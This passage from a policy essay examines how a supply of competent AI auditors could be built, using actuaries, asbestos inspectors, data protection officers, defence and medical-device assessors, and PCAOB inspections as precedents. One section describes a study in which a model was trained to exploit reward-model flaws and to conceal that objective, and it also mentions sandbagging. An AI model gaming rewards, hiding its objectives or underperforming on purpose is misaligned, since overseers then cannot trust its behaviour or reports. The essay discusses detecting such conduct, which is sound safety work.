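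AI evaluation has no such societies. If a fellowship on the actuarial model opened in 2027, it would produce its first fellows in the mid-2030s, too late for the first audits. It would be faster to adopt something like ERISA's early terms and require a few years of relevant work plus either a practical examination or proof of equivalent training. This would identify competent people quickly but wouldn't add many new ones.

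### Equitable Life and the Morris Review

Equitable Life, a British insurer founded in 1762, had excellent data and highly qualified actuaries but still failed its policyholders. Until 1988 it sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum rate for converting savings into an annuity, a yearly income for life. The guarantee seemed cheap while interest rates were high. In the 1990s interest rates fell and people were living longer, so market annuity rates fell below the guaranteed minimum.

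Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a policyholder had savings of £100,000 and a guaranteed income of £10 a year for every £100 saved, while the market rate was £7. The guarantee would pay £10,000 a year and cost the insurer about £143,000 to provide. Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus of people who used the guarantee. In this example, the cut would have reduced the savings to £70,000, so the guaranteed rate would have paid £7,000 a year, the same as the market rate on the full £100,000.

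The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in July 2000 that Equitable couldn't do this. The ruling cost Equitable about £1.5 billion, and it closed to new customers that December. The following year it cut the value of many policies by 16%.

Lord Penrose's official inquiry, published in 2004, blamed Equitable's management first and the regulators second. Equitable had paid generous bonuses and kept too little in reserve. From 1991 to 1997 the same man was both its chief executive and its appointed actuary, the person responsible for warning the board about the company's finances. The other directors lacked the skills to challenge him, and the government's actuaries didn't press hard enough.

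The Treasury then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the profession. His 2005 report described it as inward-looking and slow to modernise. The profession wrote its own standards, which were often vague, and disciplined its own members. The company directors and pension trustees who relied on actuaries' advice often couldn't tell whether it was good. Few people outside the profession could check it, and other actuaries seldom did.

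Morris recommended that the Financial Reporting Council, which already supervised the accountancy profession, independently oversee actuaries, and that an independent board set their technical standards. The Council took on both tasks in 2006. The financial regulator had already abolished the role of appointed actuary at life insurers at the end of 2004. It made company boards responsible for the reserves, split the actuary's old duties between two roles, and required auditors to take advice from an actuary independent of the company.

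Examinations may still have been useful, since Equitable's actuary could do the mathematics. But long training and a legal duty to give an opinion offered little protection when nobody else was able and willing to challenge the actuary. AI audits have the same weakness when a company's directors can't understand a technical report. A second evaluator who could reproduce part of the work would help, but that would require more of the same scarce people.

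### Can anyone check the forecasts?

Actuaries can compare some of their forecasts with what happened. If an insurer has 100,000 policyholders and each has a 0.5% chance of dying in a year, it expects 500 deaths. Chance alone would usually move the total by about 22 or less either way, if the deaths are independent. If 600 people die, the actuary knows the assumptions need to be rechecked.

Evaluators don't get this kind of feedback on catastrophes from AI. If ten developers each faced a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in ten years. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, that chance would be 90%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore do little to distinguish an evaluator who had estimated the risk correctly from one who had underestimated it tenfold.

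For common failures, AI evaluators could have much better data than they do now. Suppose an evaluator predicts that 2% of users' attempts to get past a safeguard will succeed, and the developer's logs later show 6%. The ratio of actual to expected failures is three, so the evaluator learns that the prediction was too low. This would require developers to share their logs and evaluators to record their predictions before release. The results might not apply to the next model, whereas one year's death rates usually predict the next year's fairly well.

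Equitable shows that good data on ordinary events isn't enough. Its losses came from falling interest rates, longer lives and a court ruling, each of which affected many policies at once. An AI evaluator with an excellent record on everyday failures could likewise misjudge a new kind of deception.

The actuarial syllabus has also been far more stable than anything in AI evaluation, where even METR's best-known test is becoming less useful. In 1977, the Joint Board accepted actuarial society exams in compound interest and life contingencies as proof of basic knowledge. Shalit's *JBEA Advisory Committee Seeks Applicants* lists the same two subjects for the first of the Board's exams more than 30 years later.

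A new law could still make part of the syllabus out of date. In 1977 the Board refused to count any society examination from before 1976 as proof of pension knowledge, because ERISA had introduced so many new concepts. Its own advisers had wanted to accept some of the earlier examinations, and some experienced actuaries had to sit another paper. An AI qualification could similarly have a basic paper on statistics, experimental design and computer security, which would change slowly, and another on current testing methods, which examiners would replace every year.

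Donald Grubbs, a pension actuary who had worked at the Internal Revenue Service, suggested to the 1976 panel a way to decide which outside qualifications to accept. The Board could give its own examination to people who had already passed another organisation's. If three-quarters of them passed, that would suggest the two examinations were equivalent, and if most failed, they weren't. An AI regulator could test existing courses and certificates in the same way before accepting them, if its own examination was good.

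Writing a good examination takes experts. The Joint Board's members wrote the first ones themselves but soon needed outside help. Shalit describes an advisory committee of nine actuaries who each give it 125 to 175 hours a year, or seven to ten person-months in total, while other committees draft the questions. The actuarial profession is large enough to spare that time, but the people best qualified to write questions for AI evaluators would mostly be the ones already needed for audits.

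## When a law needs inspectors by a fixed date

When the US passed its pension law in 1974, thousands of people already did the actuarial work it required. Four other laws set deadlines for work that hardly anyone was yet trained or authorised to do. They covered asbestos in American schools, personal data in Europe, the computer networks of American defence contractors, and medical devices in Europe. Three of the four deadlines moved, and there is far more evidence on how many people took up the work than on how well they did it.

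### A three-day course for asbestos inspectors

Asbestos, a mineral fibre once used in buildings for insulation and fireproofing, can cause cancer when inhaled. The Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act (AHERA) of October 1986 required every American school, public or private, to have an accredited inspector look for it. An accredited planner then had to write a plan for managing any asbestos the inspector found, and the school had to send the plan to the state by 12 October 1988. The detailed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took effect only in December 1987, so schools had ten months to comply.

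An inspector had to take a three-day course and pass an examination, and could qualify as a planner with two more days of training. The EPA suggested that states might also ask for a diploma or some experience, but it required neither, according to GAO's *EPA’s Asbestos Accreditation Program Requirements Need Strengthening* (1991).

The courses trained people quickly. The EPA began approving courses in June 1987, and about 5,000 people had passed by the following February, as Flax reported in *E.P.A.: Asbestos Advisers May Be Scarce* (1988). The agency expected another 10,000 by the end of May. It couldn't tell whether that was enough, because it didn't know how many would work on schools or whether they lived where they were needed. It later counted 50,544 "school entities", presumably including whole districts, so 15,000 people would have had to cover three or four each.

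In a survey described by Education Week, 29 state agencies wanted a later deadline and only eight were confident that all their schools would meet the existing one. The agencies blamed the shortage of certified people and courses, but also poor guidance from the EPA and school budgets set before the law.

In June 1988, Congress agreed to extend the deadline for some school districts. Under *Public Law 100-368* (1988), a district could put off its plan until 9 May 1989 if it swore that it had tried in good faith to meet the original date and showed some evidence, such as a request for bids from contractors or a letter enrolling its own staff in a course. Flax (1988) reported in *Pressure To Extend Asbestos Deadline Heeded by Congress* that observers expected the change to slow the rise in consultants' fees and give schools time to check consultants' records. A limited extension seems better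 than moving the date for everyone, since schools that had already found an inspector had no reason to wait.

About 79% of schools met the October deadline, but half of those did so by asking for more time, so only around 40% had filed a plan. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Schools File Asbestos Cleanup Plans* reported that all but 3,094 of the 50,544 had filed by late September 1989.

Congress kept only one deadline unchanged, the 9 July 1989 date by which schools had to start carrying out their plans. States had 90 days to reject a plan, so a school that filed on the last permitted day could have to start work four weeks before the state's review period ended.

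Many states hardly reviewed the plans. By mid-December 1988, Pennsylvania had looked at three of more than 400 and had sent all three back (Education Week, 1989). New York asked schools for a one-page summary of plans that typically ran to more than 150 pages. Arizona had the equivalent of one full-time reviewer, who read a tenth of each district's plans (Flax, 1989, *Questions Linger On Quality of Asbestos Efforts*). The courses had produced thousands of inspectors, but the states had hired very few people to check their work. An AI audit law could have the same result if the reports go to an office where nobody has time to read them.

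### What the inspectors missed

The EPA later sent expert inspectors to a national sample of about 200 schools in 30 communities. They checked whether the original inspectors had found the asbestos, recorded its location and condition correctly, and taken enough samples. *E.P.A. Warns 1,300 Districts of Asbestos Violations* (Flax, 1991) reports that more than a third of the original inspections were "deficient" or "seriously deficient", and that 82% of the schools had at least one asbestos-containing material that the first inspector had missed.

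The 82% sounds worse than it is, because a single overlooked fire door put a school in that group, and fire doors were among the things inspectors missed most often. A 1991 scientific review also found that undisturbed asbestos in good condition was very unlikely to harm anyone in the building. The share of deficient inspections is a better measure of bad work than the 82%.

In one New York district, inspectors also mistakenly recorded 16,766 square feet of material as damaged when it was in good condition and didn't need removing. Unnecessary removal is expensive and can release fibres that would otherwise have stayed in place.

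It is harder to say how much the short course was to blame. An official in Philadelphia told Flax that novices missed more asbestos than experienced consultants did. Of the officials GAO interviewed in 45 school districts, 18 thought their plans were only generally accurate and three thought them inaccurate. Some said the sudden demand had brought in people who didn't understand how buildings work. In one Pennsylvania district, different inspectors measured identical rooms and reported very different amounts of asbestos. But GAO hadn't chosen the districts at random, and the evidence was mostly opinion. Error rates for novices and experienced inspectors in similar schools would be much stronger evidence.

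Unclear standards may have caused some of the inspection failures. The EPA accused Hall-Kimbrell, one of the largest asbestos consultancies, of failing to identify suspect materials such as wallboard. The firm's founder told Congress that the agency hadn't made its position on wallboard clear until most of the inspections were over. Earlier in the same hearing, an EPA official had testified that the agency's documents listed wallboard and that staff had answered several of the firm's letters by phone (Flax, 1991, *E.P.A.'s Handling of Asbestos Contractor Criticized*). If the founder was right, a longer training course might not have prevented the mistake.

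Hall-Kimbrell had done an estimated $100 million of work for schools in 40 states, so the EPA had to send warnings to 1,300 districts. AI audits carry a similar risk, because a few organisations may do most of them and one organisation's misreading of the rules could affect all its clients.

Schools had to reinspect by July 1992. The EPA advised them to check even the rooms that the first inspector had thought free of asbestos (Flax, 1992, *E.P.A. Issues New Guidance On Reinspecting for Asbestos*). That gave schools a second chance to find asbestos the first inspection had missed, but by then some had spent three years following plans that left out parts of the building.

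### Did Europe really appoint 500,000 data protection officers?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, two years after its adoption. It requires public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation and checks that it follows the law. Officers need "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices", but the regulation requires no examination or minimum training. One person may serve several organisations, and an organisation may use an outside contractor.

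The main forecasts came from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that also sells certificates. It first estimated that the law would require at least 28,000 officers in Europe and the United States. For the public sector, it divided 19 million employees into agencies of 1,000 people and assumed one officer for every five agencies, which gave about 4,000. The other 24,000 were for private companies. The IAPP then applied a similar method to the rest of the world and arrived at 75,000.

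A year after the law took effect, *Study* (Fennessy, 2019) put the number of organisations with a registered officer at 500,000 in Europe alone. People soon treated this as the number of officers. The association's own white paper, *GDPR at One Year* (Fennessy), listed "500,000+ registered DPOs", and Yener and colleagues cite the figure as a count of privacy professionals.

The figure is a count of organisations, and part of it is an estimate. Regulators in 12 countries had received at least 376,306 registrations, nearly 200,000 of them in Germany. Fennessy estimated the rest from the number of businesses in each remaining country.

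In France, almost 52,000 organisations had registered an officer, but there were just under 18,000 officers, or one for every 2.9 organisations. At the same ratio, 500,000 organisations would have about 173,000 officers. Many of these officers weren't new, because Germany had required them before the GDPR. Without Germany, the estimate falls to about 104,000. The French ratio may not hold elsewhere, and a quarter of organisations with an officer told an IAPP survey that they had more than one.

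Even after this correction, the forecast was far too low, perhaps partly because many organisations appointed an officer without having to. The 75,000 covered the whole world, and the association had expected at least 28,000 in Europe and the United States combined. Nearly three-quarters of organisations subject to the GDPR had an officer, whether or not the law required one.

Employers found so many officers mainly among their own staff. Nine in ten IAPP members surveyed before the deadline said they would reassign an existing employee, according to Dark Reading's *75,000 Data Protection Officers Needed By 2018 To Handle EU Law*. Members of a privacy association were more likely than most to have a suitable colleague already, as the survey acknowledged. But employers without one could still train somebody, hire a contractor or simply pick a manager and send the name to the regulator.

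To find out what these officers could do, 25 European data protection authorities questioned organisations and officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the knowledge they needed and were free to do the job without instructions. But the authorities also found that some organisations required to have an officer had never appointed one, and that others gave their officer too little time, money or training. Some officers had conflicting duties or no direct route to senior management.

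These were mostly the respondents' own accounts, and they are probably too favourable because few officers will tell a regulator that they don't understand the law.

Reassigning staff can also damage independence. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. The same person was making decisions about personal data and checking whether those decisions were lawful.

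### Assessors for American defence contractors

The US Defense Department, now called the Department of War, has long required contractors to protect sensitive unclassified information. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme is meant to check that they do. Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment, according to the Department of War's *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025). Phase II was due a year later and would have required a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessment organisation for many new contracts.

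Assessors must meet much stricter requirements than asbestos inspectors did. A certified assessor needs three years' experience in cybersecurity, a year in audit or assessment and a recognised security qualification, as well as a CMMC course and examination. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, the programme's accreditation body, the Cyber AB, reported 748 certified assessors and 98 authorised assessment organisations, with another 547 organisations applying.

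About 76,000 companies needed a Level 2 certificate, and fewer than 1,100 (1.4%) had one by February 2026, according to Pacific CMMC Intelligence (2026), a compliance newsletter. The Cyber AB's figures that month showed 125 new certificates and 60 new assessors but only one new assessment organisation (ISI, *CMMC Bottleneck*, 2026). Assessors were qualifying much faster than the organisations that would have to employ them.

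The full programme would have needed far more assessors. A certificate lasts three years, so 76,000 companies would need about 25,300 assessments a year. Each takes a team of at least two assessors. If the 748 include the team leaders, they could form at most 374 teams, each of which would have to complete 68 assessments a year, more than one a week.

Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* argued that there was no shortage. Over the period it examined, assessors had issued 1,265 certificates and had capacity for another 1,222. Summit 7 sells help with compliance, so it benefits if contractors think the problem is their own preparation. But in May, experts quoted by Host (2026) in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* complained of long waits and too few assessment organisations.

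Both accounts could be accurate. Most contractors had not yet needed a certificate, so many had not asked for an assessment. Assessors in one region may also have been idle while companies elsewhere waited for months. But spare capacity for 1,222 companies is very weak evidence of what would have happened if tens of thousands had applied.

On 13 July 2026, four months before the deadline, the Department of War (2026) suspended Phase II but left the self-assessments in place, and began a review of the programme. The review's stated aims included faster procurement and fewer barriers for smaller businesses. The Small Business Administration (2026) welcomed the decision because of the cost to small contractors. A shortage of assessors may still have contributed to the suspension, since it would have raised the price of assessments. In *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026), the accountancy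 firm BDO described the suspension as temporary and said assessments were continuing.

The suspension was unfortunate for anyone who had just paid to become an assessor. It could also make the next deadline harder to meet, because people and firms will be less willing to train for work that the government may cancel with four months' notice. There is little public evidence so far on how accurate the assessments are.

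### Fewer bodies to approve medical devices

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies check most medium-risk and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them. Most are private firms, and national authorities decide which ones are competent. A 2017 regulation tightened the rules, partly in response to a scandal over French breast implants filled with industrial silicone. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years.

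Someone who reviews a device's technical file needs a relevant degree and four years' professional experience, including two with that kind of device or technology, so a short course isn't enough. An organisation also has to pass a joint assessment by national and EU experts, which often takes well over a year.

The supply of notified bodies therefore fell just as the work increased. The number dropped from roughly 80 in the early 2010s to fewer than 60 by the time of the new regulation. Authorities designated the first one under the new rules in January 2019 and had designated about 20 by the time the rules began to apply in May 2021. That was a year later than planned, officially because of the pandemic.

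Old certificates were due to expire by May 2024 at the latest. In January 2023 the European Commission proposed to extend them because too few new ones would be ready in time. According to its figures, manufacturers held 22,793 old certificates, 17,095 of which would expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 they had submitted 8,120 applications for new ones, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline. One new certificate doesn't always replace exactly one old one, but that can't explain such a large gap.

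The Commission feared that hospitals would run out of some devices. It blamed the notified bodies' lack of capacity and manufacturers who had prepared too slowly. Both probably mattered, since even if the notified bodies had decided all 8,120 applications instantly, most of the old certificates would still have had no replacement.

In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Like the American schools, manufacturers got more time only if they could show they had started. They had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September. The number of notified bodies had grown to about 50 by 2025.

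The new bodies may well be better than the old ones, but no one has tested this with a re-inspection like the EPA's. The delay itself poses a safety risk, because devices approved under the weaker rules can stay on sale up to four and a half years longer than planned.

### Moving the date or lowering the bar

| | Asbestos inspectors | Data protection officers | CMMC assessors | Notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
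| Original deadline | October 1988 | May 2018 | November 2026 | May 2020 for the rules; May 2024 for old certificates |
| Need | 50,544 school entities | Forecast of 75,000 posts worldwide | About 76,000 companies | 22,793 old certificates |
| Supply | About 15,000 people expected by May 1988 | About 173,000 people in Europe, at the French ratio | 748 assessors in 98 organisations | 36 bodies at the end of 2022 |
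| Training | Three days, plus two for planners | No fixed minimum | Three years' security experience, one in audit, course and examination | Degree and four years' experience for file reviewers |
| What slipped | Plans, by up to seven months; state reviews | No change to the date | Phase II suspended | Rules by one year; old certificates to 2027 or 2028 |
| Evidence on quality | Over a third of inspections deficient | Regulators found gaps in resources and independence | Little so far | Stricter entry, results unknown |

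Deadlines seem to move when qualified people are scarce. They moved in three of the four cases, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because scarcity was an openly stated reason for only two of the delays, the asbestos deferral and the 2023 extension on medical devices. The official reasons for the other two were the pandemic and the burden on small businesses.

The GDPR's deadline held because employers could appoint almost anyone and share one officer among several organisations. The pension law's deadline for enrolled actuaries also held, helped by easier terms for early applicants. When qualified people are scarce, legislators apparently struggle to keep both the deadline and the standard. The FRONTIER Act's one-year period starts only when a licensed verifier has room for a client, in an attempt to avoid this trade-off.

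The evidence that short courses increase the number of inspectors faster than their skill comes almost entirely from asbestos inspectors, and unclear guidance could explain some of their errors. The CMMC programme and the medical-device rules required years of experience and brought in few people, but nobody has shown that those people make fewer mistakes. A better test would have been to compare the error rate of asbestos inspectors in Illinois, which required six months' experience for accreditation, with the rate in a state that accepted the three-day course alone.

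Existing professionals took on a new title most readily under the GDPR. Most notified bodies designated under the new rules had likewise worked under the old ones, but the stricter assessment kept out some of their former competitors. CMMC's experience requirement means that assessors must come from existing security work, which can leave fewer specialists to help contractors prepare. Asbestos inspection, by contrast, offered so much work and required such a short course that it attracted many people with no background in buildings.

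Accounting and security firms could probably supply most of the AI compliance auditors that Illinois will need in 2028 by giving existing staff new titles. This would help much less with evaluations, because a security assessor with a new title still wouldn't know how to tell whether a model was deliberately underperforming, and a three-day course is unlikely to teach them.

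## Whether credentials and inspections show that auditors are competent

Accounting and security firms can give their staff AI audit titles by 2028, but clients and regulators will still have to work out which of those people can do the job. Several organisations sell certificates meant to show this, but these mostly test knowledge of rules and procedures, and none appears to require a candidate to evaluate a frontier model. Inspectors can learn more by checking finished audits, and examiners can learn still more by hiding faults and seeing whether auditors find them.

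### The certificates on offer

ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in 2025. Candidates must already hold ISACA's main auditing certificate, or have both an accounting or internal audit qualification and a job in IT audit or advice, according to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. It costs $459 for members and $599 for others, according to *What is AAIA*, a page by Training Camp, which sells preparation courses. Certificate holders must complete ten hours of AI training a year.

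According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46% of the marks are for running AI systems, 33% for governance and risk, and 21% for audit techniques, including the use of AI in audits. Testing is one of seven topics in the largest part. ISACA also lists 23 tasks, such as checking whether a company has named an owner for each AI risk. One of the few tasks that mention models is to check whether they are "aligned to business objectives, policies, and procedures". None of the tasks covers dangerous abilities or sandbagging.

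Anyone can take the exam for the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP), which the privacy association IAPP has offered since April 2024. It has 100 questions, 15 of them unscored, and covers how AI systems work, the laws that apply to them and how organisations manage the risks. About 30% of the questions are based on scenarios, according to Training Camp's *What is AIGP*. IAPP says in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* that a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in AI development, but the minimum it recommends is 30 hours' study, which is little preparation for that task.

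ForHumanity, a non-profit, trains auditors to check compliance with particular laws, including the EU's AI Act and New York City's rules on automated hiring. The training is free and open to anyone, and most of the lectures are recorded. Candidates must first take a foundation course, and they qualify by passing examinations. ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems* explains that its auditors work from criteria that a company either meets or doesn't. Such criteria should help two auditors reach the same verdict, but they suit a question such as "Has the company appointed an ethics committee?" much better than "Could this model help someone build a weapon?"

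The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors doesn't yet offer a certificate. When it began in late 2023, its founders planned a code of conduct, training curricula and eventually a certification programme (Matsakis, *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*). In May 2026 it was still working on the code and on a way to recognise other organisations' training (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*).

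Shea Brown is a founding member of that association and runs BABL AI, which sells both audits and a certificate. BABL AI's *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, one of them on bias, accuracy and the statistics of testing. Candidates complete a project and an examination. BABL says its training prepares people to work under a more experienced auditor, a more modest promise than IAPP's.

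| Certificate | Who can take it | How candidates qualify | Known holders | Oversight group it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA (ISACA) | People with a recognised audit or accounting qualification | Multiple-choice examination | No figure found | Compliance auditors |
| AIGP (IAPP) | Anyone | Multiple-choice examination | Fewer than 4,000, from a weak source | AI governance staff |
| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Anyone who takes the foundation course | Examinations on a particular law or scheme | No figure found | Compliance auditors |
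| AI & Algorithm Auditor (BABL AI) | Students of its five courses | Examination and project | No figure found | Junior compliance auditors |

The AIGP figure comes from an article on the news site AlgeriaTech that urges readers to get the certificate. White's *Caitlyn Tobey receives the IAPP's 100,000th certification* reports that IAPP has issued more than 100,000 certificates in total, but most of those must be for privacy. Whatever the true numbers are, they would be a poor measure of the supply of frontier evaluators, because someone could hold all four certificates without ever having tried to get a model to do something dangerous.

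For a compliance auditor, the AAIA's entry conditions may matter more than its examination, because a holder must already have qualified in a field where people learn to sample records, question managers and write up evidence. A regulator could reasonably ask for that background in the Illinois audits, along with proof that someone on the team understands the technical claims.

### Do licences and certificates predict good work?

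Nobody seems to have compared audits by people with AI certificates to audits by people without them. The best evidence comes from older occupations, and the findings differ depending on whether researchers looked at the qualification or the score.

Accountants are the closest comparison. American states gradually raised the education requirement for a public accountant's licence to 150 college credit hours, roughly a fifth year of study. Because they did so in different years, *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) could compare people who qualified under the old and new rules. After the change, about 15% fewer people took the licensing examination for the first time, and the lost candidates included strong ones as well as weak ones. Those who qualified under the stricter rule had no more successful careers than the others and left public accounting at similar rates.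 Careers are an indirect measure of quality, so the extra year may have improved some audits without employers noticing.

*What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (Kane, Rockoff and Staiger, 2008) used a more direct measure. It compared how much pupils' test scores improved under certified teachers, uncertified teachers and teachers on fast-track schemes, all hired by New York City. The average differences between these groups were at most a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Teachers with the same certificate and experience differed far more from one another.

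Examination scores predict doctors' later performance better. Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors who had taken a practical examination with actors playing patients. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on communication later had 38% more complaints that medical authorities upheld. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital admissions in Pennsylvania under doctors who had trained abroad. A score one standard deviation higher on a written licensing examination was associated with a 4% lower risk of the patient dying. These doctors weren't assigned to patients at random, so higher-scoring doctors may have worked in better hospitals.

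All the doctors in both studies had passed their exams, so the useful information was in their scores, which a certificate usually doesn't show. An AI regulator that recognised an examination could ask for candidates' scores.

Even a fairly good examination sorts people only roughly. Suppose the correlation between examination scores and the quality of someone's audits is 0.3, and half the candidates pass. A randomly chosen candidate who passed will then be a better auditor than a randomly chosen one who failed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the examination told us nothing. That difference may be worth a few hundred dollars in fees, but it isn't a good reason to trust an audit without checking it.

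### How the PCAOB inspects audits

American regulators inspect audit firms as well as licensing accountants. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies and publish the results. The PCAOB conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms at least every three years.

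The inspectors choose some of the firm's finished audits and examine parts of each. Part I.A of their report lists the audits with the most serious problems, those in which the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence to support it. In one Deloitte audit listed there, the auditors had tested too small a sample of a company's revenue.

The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a finding, by inspection year. The figures are from Ho and Flook (2026), *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

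| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they examined across all firms in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). They found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Licensed accountants led these audits and could draw on detailed standards and decades of experience.

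### Why a deficiency rate is not an error rate

The PCAOB mostly picks audits that it thinks are likely to have problems, so its results don't show that a third of all BDO's audits are bad. Of the 64 audits covered in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the board chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, and a team that looks at current topics chose the other four. The PCAOB warns that the selection isn't a representative sample and that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

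All three of Deloitte's deficient audits were among the 48 risky ones, a rate of 6%, and none were among the 12 random ones. But 12 is a very small sample. If 20% of all Deloitte's audits had a serious deficiency, a random 12 would still include none about 7% of the time. In 2024 the random group was again 12 audits with no deficiencies. Together, the two random samples are hard to reconcile with a rate above about 12%, which still leaves a wide range.

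Selecting risky audits for inspection probably makes the published deficiency rate too high. But inspectors look at only part of each audit, so they will miss deficiencies in the rest. Finding out which error is larger would require a bigger random sample and some complete reviews.

A deficiency also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. If an auditor never checked the stock in a warehouse, the stock may still all be there. Inspectors often can't tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public statements but not the company's own books.

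The rates also depend on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the four largest firms improved as much as the latest reports suggest. Extending the earlier trend would have given a combined rate of 14–17% for 2025, but the actual rate was 8%. The post estimates a one in 14,000 chance that luck alone would produce the fall from 20% to 8%. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports also had dates spread over nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the new board to remove findings, though it describes this as speculation.

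The calculation rules out luck if the board chose similar audits in both years, but it doesn't show whether auditing improved or inspections became more lenient. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which is evidence against favouritism towards the biggest firms, but greater leniency towards every firm would produce the same pattern.

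An AI regulator could copy the inspections and avoid the sampling problem, because if six developers each have one compliance audit a year, an inspector can read all six. But a firm with two clients can only score 0%, 50% or 100% in a year, so it would take many years to tell a good firm from a lucky one. An inspector who reads only the evaluator's files also has the same blind spot as the PCAOB. The inspector may be able to confirm that the evaluator ran every test properly, but won't find a dangerous ability that none of the tests detected.

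### Hiding faults for auditors to find

It is easier to tell whether auditors missed something if you know in advance what was there. Airport security agencies test screeners this way by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with fake weapons. In 2015, according to press reports at the time, American screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that a review of the screeners' paperwork would not have revealed.

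*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran on AI auditors in March 2025. AI companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the flaws. The resulting model aimed to please reward models, even where that made its answers worse. It also exploited flaws that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than how to exploit the flaws it was trained on. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit any of this.

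Four teams of researchers then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, trying to trick the model into revealing the objective, and using a technique that picks out concepts inside the network. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

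This result is encouraging evidence that people can find a hidden objective, at least when they have good access and somebody has put one there. It is much weaker evidence about why the fourth team, which had the least access, failed. Even if access had made no difference and one of the four teams was always going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The teams also differed in skill and experience. Swapping their access on a second model would have helped to separate the effect of those differences from the effect of access.

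### What planted faults can and can't measure

An exam for AI auditors, modelled on those for penetration testers, could ask them to find faults planted in models and score their confidence as well as their answers. If an auditor says they are 80% sure of their judgement on each of twenty models, about sixteen of those judgements should be right.

The main difficulty in testing auditors on faulty models is getting enough models. An auditor who finds eight faults out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. To reliably distinguish an auditor who finds 90% of faults from one who finds 70%, an examiner would need about 60 faulty models for each auditor. At three days per model, each auditor's test would take most of a working year. A practical examination would therefore have to use faults that a candidate can find in an hour or two, or test organisations rather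 than individuals and build up results over several years.

Anthropic's model is now useless for examining anyone who has read about it, so examiners would need to keep training new ones.

Examiners would also have to decide what AI help to allow. In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which solved it 13% of the time working alone and 42% of the time when another agent combined many separate investigations. Today's models would presumably do better. Auditors use such tools at work, so an examination without them would be unrealistic, but allowing them might let a weak candidate pass.

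Planted faults may also be unrepresentative, since a hidden objective that develops by accident during training might leave different traces. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because an auditor who misses a fault that others find in a day will probably miss subtler ones.

Planting faults for auditors to find cannot test whether they will report bad news about a paying client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors, suggests that willingness to do so can matter more than skill. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. A central fund paid those factories' auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Under the old rules,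 auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it, although they knew how to measure it correctly. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

### A clearinghouse that chooses the auditor

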